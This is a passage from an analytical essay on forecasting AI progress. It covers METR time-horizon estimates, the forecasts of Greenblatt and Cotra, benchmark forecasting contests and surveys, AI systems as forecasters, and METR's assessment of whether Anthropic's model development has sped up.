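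Joining the charts can also create a false slowdown. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the second set in February 2026, and the November record on the third set is 27 hours. A line between those two points gives a doubling time of about eight months, which might be mistaken for a drop in progress to less than half its earlier speed. METR's own estimate for November shows no such drop.

The original 170 tasks allow a cleaner test over a shorter period, because METR used them for every model in the next table. Both forecasts start from METR's estimate of a 56-minute time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

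| Model | Released | Forecast at 7 months | Forecast at 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 75 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95 min | 142 min | 138 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 min | 265 min | 289 min |

The four-month rate was again much more accurate. The result for any one model is weak evidence. For example, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which includes both forecasts. But all three models exceeded the slower forecast, and two were within 10% of the faster one. I think this shows that the speed-up was real on METR's own measure, however unreliable the November number may be.

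### The tasks that need judgement

The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks whose answers a program can check. METR also tested the models on work that is harder to score, with mixed results. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on these tasks too, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

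Two kinds of judgement task are far too few to establish a trend, and forecasters can't extrapolate from a result of "none useful". Scores could stay at zero for years or rise above it within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. For now, the forecasts below cover only checkable software tasks.

### Greenblatt: steady progress after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt wrote *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* in August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. He had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He observed that progress had involved no "very large jumps", despite much more reinforcement learning and several very large training runs. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

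He forecast that the time horizon would double every 170 days for about two years, which implies a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028. For 20 November 2026, it implies 15.5 hours if GPT-5 started at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 24 hours if it started at 3 hours 34 minutes, the higher estimate from METR's second task set. His forecast was therefore either 0.8 doublings too low or almost exactly right, depending on which GPT-5 estimate is used.

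His rate looks too slow by either estimate, since 3.6 months is about 110 days. He also gave a 25% chance that models would manage one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and calculated that this would require time horizons to double every 96 days. METR's latest doubling time is much closer to 96 days than to 170. It is too early to settle either forecast, but most of the evidence since August 2025 counts against his revision.

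One reader asked at the time whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Forecasters worry about overreacting to a jump, but they can also overreact to the absence of one. Three months later, Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks.

### A slowdown expected in 2026 or 2027

In February 2026, after METR's January revision, one analyst wrote on an internet forum that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months, and that this probably wouldn't last. Companies had been increasing reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base. Once it took up a large share of their computing budgets, they could increase it only as fast as those budgets grew. The analyst's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and an eventual return to seven-month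 doublings.

The forecast combines two of the three rules. Under it, the slope changes only temporarily, but the gain in level lasts. Two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, a gain equal to two extra years of progress on that trend. Growth would then return to the old pace.

If the slowdown had begun right after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the second task set, the best model in November 2026 would have reached about 17 hours. Without a slowdown, it would have reached about 57 hours. The actual figure was 27 hours, but the new tasks make the comparison nearly worthless. METR's fitted rate is better evidence and shows no slowdown, although a slowdown that began in the summer would barely change a line fitted to many months of models. The analyst's forecast also runs until the end of 2027. It has therefore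 been neither confirmed nor refuted, and its mechanism is still plausible.

### Cotra: a forecast revised after seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because the recent pace might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

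Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

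Her January forecast looks better than her March one when compared with METR's November figure of 27 hours. The January median of 24 hours is within 0.2 doublings of that figure, while the March forecast of 100 hours is 1.9 doublings too high. At METR's current rate, the record would reach about 35 hours by 31 December, still inside her January range.

That verdict could be unfair to her. She was guessing at the horizon on the kind of tasks METR used in March, and she doubted that METR could make enough longer ones to measure it. The November tasks are harder. If a model with a 27-hour horizon on them would have had a 100-hour horizon on the old tasks, her revision was right. Nobody can check this now, because the old tasks stop at 30 hours. But the model's horizons on the two sets of tasks would have to differ by a factor of almost four, and the January change of tasks changed no model's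 horizon by more than a factor of about 2.4.

METR's staff anticipated the same difficulty. In an informal poll, ten to twelve of them on average put the chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 at 68%, and the chance that it would pass 32 hours at 29%, provided METR still reported something like the old measure. They put the chance of a clear answer at only about 60%. If the November figure counts, the horizon has already passed 16 hours and is close to 32. That would be a respectable forecast, though two questions about one number can't show whether the staff are well calibrated.

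### What a forecaster should have made of Opus 4.6

The rise from five hours to 12 in ten weeks is a doubling about every 1.9 months, much faster than the seven-month or four-month trend. Forecasters are tempted to project the newest rate after a jump like this. The table gives forecasts of the record for 20 November 2026, made by applying the three rules to this jump with each of the older trends.

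| Rule | Old trend of 7 months | Old trend of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend | 16 hours | 39 hours |
| Level shift | 31 hours | 62 hours |
| Slope change | 380 hours | 380 hours |

Because the tasks changed, we can't choose between the first two rules. But that change can't explain the third rule's error, which was 14 times too high. Cotra's guess of over 100 hours was much more moderate. It implies a doubling about every three and a half months from Opus 4.6 onwards, so in effect she accepted the jump as a lasting gain and extended the recent trend rather than the jump itself.

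The jump may also have been smaller than it looked. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and in March 2026 METR recalculated the models' horizons without them. Most changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The four-month trend from Opus 4.5 had predicted about 7 hours 35 minutes for Opus 4.6's release date, so there was hardly a jump on the private tasks alone.

Almost all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks in which the model has to make AI code run better. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had never passed it. On three others, the pass rate rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation generally. The gain was therefore probably real but narrow, even though it produced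 a large jump on a chart that people read as a measure of overall software ability.

### Doubts about the level

Much of the criticism of METR's chart concerns how long the horizons really are. The fitted curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task. Models sometimes fail these tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though it was credited with more successes.

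The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times are likely to be overestimates, because an upward error makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this noise might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR had also found a mistake in its own fitting, which inflated recent horizons by up to about 20% until it corrected them in March.

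Correcting for failed human attempts raises the estimates instead. METR averages only the successful attempts, and when ErnestScribbler included the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times made the models' confidence intervals 14% wider. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

If all of METR's tasks took people twice as long as it estimates, a one-hour horizon would become two hours and a 27-hour horizon would become 54, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR has also found that horizons differ greatly in length across fields but grow along similar exponential trends. A forecaster can therefore doubt that any model has a 27-hour horizon and still trust the estimated growth rate.

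Some errors are less evenly spread. In METR's analysis, noise in the task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5 but a large difference to that of Opus 4.6, which was closest to the upper end of the task set. If the newest horizon should be 40% lower and the older ones are right, correcting it lengthens the doubling time over the 20 months to November 2026 from 4.2 months to 5.0. The same correction has a much larger effect over the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, where it lengthens the doubling time from 1.9 months to 4.6.

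### Doubts about the rate

The rate also has problems, including the choice of models. METR published doubling times for three periods on each of its first two task sets. For the longest period, it had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

| Models released from | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
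| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth in the two later periods, while changing the starting year from 2019 to 2024 roughly halved it. The choice of period therefore affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks, and a forecaster has to make it before using any of METR's statistics. The November doubling time of about 110 days is longer than the 89 days in the last row, but the tasks and models differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether progress slowed.

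ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust but could not test one possible bias. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the chart would understate growth. If this bias had halved the newest horizon and left the first one unchanged, the true horizon would have risen from one hour to 54 since March 2025, doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 4.2. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

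A finding by Nguyen and Fithian affects the rate more directly. They inferred each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and found that difficulty was flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. They suspect that going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one was quite a small step.

Nguyen and Fithian's finding bears on past growth more than on the forecasts in this section. On METR's enlarged task set, horizons grew from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is about four doublings, three of which fall within the flat stretch. Growth since then has been above that stretch, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If the early doublings were easier, and later ones came at least as quickly, this suggests that ability was improving faster than the chart shows. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons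 have grown exponentially.

### Whether the vertical axis means anything

A more radical objection, made by a critic on an internet forum, is that no chart of AI capability has a good vertical axis. A good axis would have equal steps, so that one more unit always meant the same improvement. The critic argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. The Epoch index gets its equal steps by assuming a shape for the curve that links ability to scores, and a different assumption would space the models differently.

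Measuring progress in hours, a real unit, may not avoid the problem. The critic points out that on METR's tasks, the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in step with the share of tasks solved, at about one doubling for every six percentage points. The exponential trend in horizons therefore corresponds to a nearly linear trend in the raw score. The critic suggests this happens because the time people need tends to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential gains in hours.

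Treating hours as a literal measure of progress also gives odd results. Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to the record, more than all earlier AI systems combined, but few people would call one version update a greater advance than the whole earlier history of the field. The same update raised the raw score by roughly eight percentage points, so how large the advance looks depends on the measure.

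The critic offers a similar explanation for the speed-up of 2024. METR's task set combined 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks and five large research problems. The trend line steepens at about the point where models had finished the short actions and moved on to the longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster from there on. The continued fast growth in 2025 doesn't refute this, because models were still working through the same longer tasks. Fast growth on METR's new tasks is some evidence against it, but only if those tasks don't also separate models more sharply.

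These are good reasons not to read the chart as a measure of how fast intelligence is growing. They weaken Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts much less, because both predicted hours on METR's tasks, and those predictions can be tested whatever the hours mean. A trend can help predict its own next value even if its steps aren't equal. The objections matter more when a forecaster uses the doubling time to argue that AI in general has sped up, or picks a number of hours at which AI will be able to replace a researcher.

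Hours may not even be a useful label for tasks that take hundreds of them. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failed test, but they can split a month-long project quite well, and a year-long project nearly always has to be split. Long projects may mostly be bundles of shorter tasks, and METR already refuses to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. If most large software projects are like that, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, and its time horizon would increase sharply without a similar increase in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it, which might take two months for a six-month project.

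## Contests to predict AI benchmark scores

Greenblatt and Cotra chose their own questions. In a forecasting contest, the organisers set the benchmark, deadline and scoring rule in advance, and many people answer the same questions. That makes it easier to tell one forecaster's mistake from a result that surprised nearly everyone.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The other two tested how well models recognised actions in videos and classified images altered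 to fool them. The table gives the forecasts for the first deadline.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low | No |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too low | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high | Yes |

Only half of the results fell within the forecasters' 90% ranges. The biggest miss was on MATH, where the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The benchmark's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, so extending that trend would have predicted almost no progress. The forecasters predicted faster progress, with best scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Even Steinhardt was surprised by their optimism. Less than a year after the contest opened, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, close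 to their forecast for 2025.

Minerva's result came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. A forecast for a single date can look terrible or quite good depending on whether a jump comes just before or just after that date.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some of their ranges could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on the width of its ranges. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

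### The year after Minerva

Forecasters for the June 2023 deadline had to decide how to account for the jump. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compares their forecasts with his own, registered in July 2022. The MATH record reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (41st percentile), while the MMLU result was above his median (66th percentile). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did.

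Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already have given about 74%.

Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check that too. He had looked at overall trends, then listed specific improvements that might raise the MATH score, rather than simply projecting Minerva's jump forward. He found it easy to imagine these improvements adding a combined 14 points; the actual gain was about 18. He had identified most of the causes but had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data.

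His success also depended on the contest's rules. The team that set the 2023 record had another method that scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the rules excluded. Within weeks of the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a tool for running code, which the rules also excluded because the test was meant for people without calculators.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then revised their forecasts. The institute has graded the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are known.

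For MATH in 2024, the AI experts' final median was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. The superforecasters' first forecasts had a 95th percentile of 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%. Many of them seem not to have known about Minerva, and they raised their forecasts in the later stage. One participant cited the 2021 contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

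| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. The experts' 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's 8%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their underestimates of AI didn't come from a general tendency to expect slow progress.

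The institute also compared its forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, and perhaps more accurate than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

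That result favors extrapolation, but it can't be applied directly to AI benchmarks. The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. MATH scores changed quickly, so a forecast of no change would have been very wrong.

### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey on AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected unusually fast progress.

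OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which considerably raised the starting scores on two of the five benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the share of forecasters' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none | 87% |
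| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none | 77% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is that of a human expert's solution.)

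The forecasters were much better calibrated than those in the 2021 contest. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of their 80% ranges contained the actual score, which is almost ideal. But those 684 ranges cover only five outcomes in one year, and one more surprise like Cybench would have made the forecasters look overconfident.

Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better. OSWorld's owners changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI later raised its reported OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

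Forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of forecasters' 80% ranges contained it. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

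### What followed three jumps

Scores on three of the contests' benchmarks jumped just before or during the forecasting period. The table shows the scores as odds, as in the section on saturation.

| Benchmark | Before the jump | After | A year later | Odds multiplied in the jump | Odds multiplied in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 6.9% | 50.3% | 69.6% | 14 | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 55% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
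| FrontierMath, 2024 | 2% | 24% | 40.7% | 15 | 2.2 |

In all three cases, the record rose less in the following year than it had during the jump, even though the jumps took only between a few weeks and eleven months. Extrapolating any of these jumps at the same rate would have predicted a score of 95% or more a year later. Predicting no change in the record would also have been wrong, by 9 to 19 points.

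A level-shift forecast is harder to test because it needs an earlier trend, and FrontierMath was only a month old and had none. For MATH, the path that forecasters predicted in 2021 can substitute for that trend. They expected the score to rise from 12.7% in June 2022 to 21% in June 2023, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.8. Increasing the odds by the same factor from Minerva's 50.3% gives a score of 65%, fairly close to the actual 69.6%.

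The 2025 forecasters seem to have reacted to o3 roughly correctly, but slightly too strongly. Before OpenAI announced o3's result, their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the final score. Afterwards it was about 10% too high. They also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, the other benchmark where o3 had made a big difference, and underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld, where o3 hadn't. These errors suggest that people expect slightly too much progress on benchmarks with a recent jump and too little on those without one, though two benchmarks of each kind are too few to establish a pattern.

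The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the FrontierMath record to clearly exceed 50% by December, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he updated too much on o3. Part of the jump came from the difference in measurement described earlier, since o3 never scored more than about 19% in Epoch AI's own tests.

### Whether the reasons mattered

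The survey data can't show whether people who extended recent rates did better than those who used longer trends or expected a slowdown. Only a few dozen people explained their benchmark forecasts, and many of the explanations were vague.

The forecasters' explanations offer limited evidence on whether extrapolation helped. On RE-Bench, forecasters who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than others did, and the outcome of 1.13 fell in their range. Those who predicted higher scores mostly argued that companies would work hard on such tasks or that reasoning models were well suited to them. On Cybench, people who made low forecasts often cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending a trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

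Some forecasters of SWE-bench Verified scores argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve, and their forecasts were too high. Many revenue forecasters assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion, so the forecasts were too low mainly because growth sped up.

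Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). These expectations are at best a rough proxy for their forecasting methods, since someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence about human-level AI.

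Some people who expected fast progress still did well. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of its staff finished 10th and 16th out of 413, and Kokotajlo finished 41st. All three did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress. Cotra, who came third, reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3.

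### The 2026 survey and the expert panel

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Most of its questions are about the situation on 31 December, so nobody can score them yet. One is about the doubling time of METR's time horizons, which users of the betting site Manifold are also predicting in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* Their odds from early in the year implied a median of just under four months and a 5% chance of more than seven.

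METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is very close to that median, so bettors who relied on the recent rate are ahead of those who expected a return to the old one. But under the market's rules, METR's new tasks count only if they are a clear successor to the old set and comparably difficult.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

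Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate rather than the faster one it had measured since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left. The final result isn't in, but the medians were almost certainly too low unless METR's change of tasks makes the comparison impossible.

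The experts were even more cautious in their longer forecast, with a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from 3 hours 6 minutes, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The median expert therefore either expected progress to become much slower than both trends or gave the trends little weight.

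In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert's estimate was 60%.

If the experts thought a solution had the same chance of arriving in each remaining year, given that it hadn't arrived already, their 60% implied a chance of only about 6% per year. The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Across all of LEAP's questions, differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

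### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now enter forecasting contests themselves. In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, a team made up of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters on questions about politics, business, science and other subjects. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

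so zero is a tie. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists averages of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 for the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Extending a straight line through those results would have predicted about −30 for spring 2026. The actual score was −1.25, and in the summer it was −0.26, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either season. The apparent decline in 2025 may have been mostly noise, since the margins of error were around ten points.

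LEAP's panellists had also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on a similar test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the best AI systems had probably drawn level by July 2026, but the forecasts were about AI beating superforecasters. *The copier line*, an analysis of the results, gives a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system's advantage over the superforecasters, which is consistent with a tie.

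Skill at general forecasting may not carry over to predicting jumps in AI. Metaculus prompts its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for most news questions but would have been poor advice for forecasting MATH scores in 2022.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well six models forecast scientific advances. They built a benchmark, CUSP, from 4,760 advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026, and tested each model mainly on advances that came after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79% of the time. But when the models had to say whether a described advance would happen, none was right more than 53% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

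All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months. Part of the error comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the questions, since the date test included only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its predictions for later advances could be years too late but only a few months too early. A fairer test of timing would set the questions before anyone knew the answers, as the contests do, and include advances that never happened.

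## Anthropic's 2026 speed-up: one jump or a faster trend

In November 2026, forecasters had to interpret a jump in the rate of AI progress itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is secret, and the public part fits more than one explanation.

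### What METR saw

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

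Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to reveal which conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers know which ones they can't fully check. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even seeing all of it might not settle the matter.

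METR thinks Anthropic is probably progressing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear answers.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The links between the internal and public scores are sparse, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for a speed-up, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

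### How firm the estimate is

Using this method, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But this interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the analyst's choices, such as which models to include and where to put the break in the trend. Under other choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9.

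In April, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family of models larger than its Opus models, the estimated speed-up already depended heavily on the date chosen for the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the two dates that Anthropic tried. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a ratio of 4.28) with the break at Opus 4.6, released in February. The second ratio relied almost entirely on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Seven months later, METR's estimate, which drew on more models, was very close to the lower ratio, so the rate taken from the jump alone was far too high, as it had been with the earlier technologies.

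When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the steep rise is a correction rather than real progress. Or competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores and make 1.9 the better guide to Anthropic's real progress. The public data don't support one explanation over the other.

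METR's time horizons don't show AI progress becoming twice as fast. If capability across the industry had begun rising at double the rate, the doubling time should have fallen from roughly four months to about two. Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 months in November. The comparison is rough because their tasks were new and they tested public models from several companies.

### The company's own figure

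Whether the ratio is just above or just below two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied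 a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its May review of Anthropic's February report. It objected that Anthropic had considered full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

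Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The data don't show whether the observed ratio is above two, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

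### A slope, a jump or both

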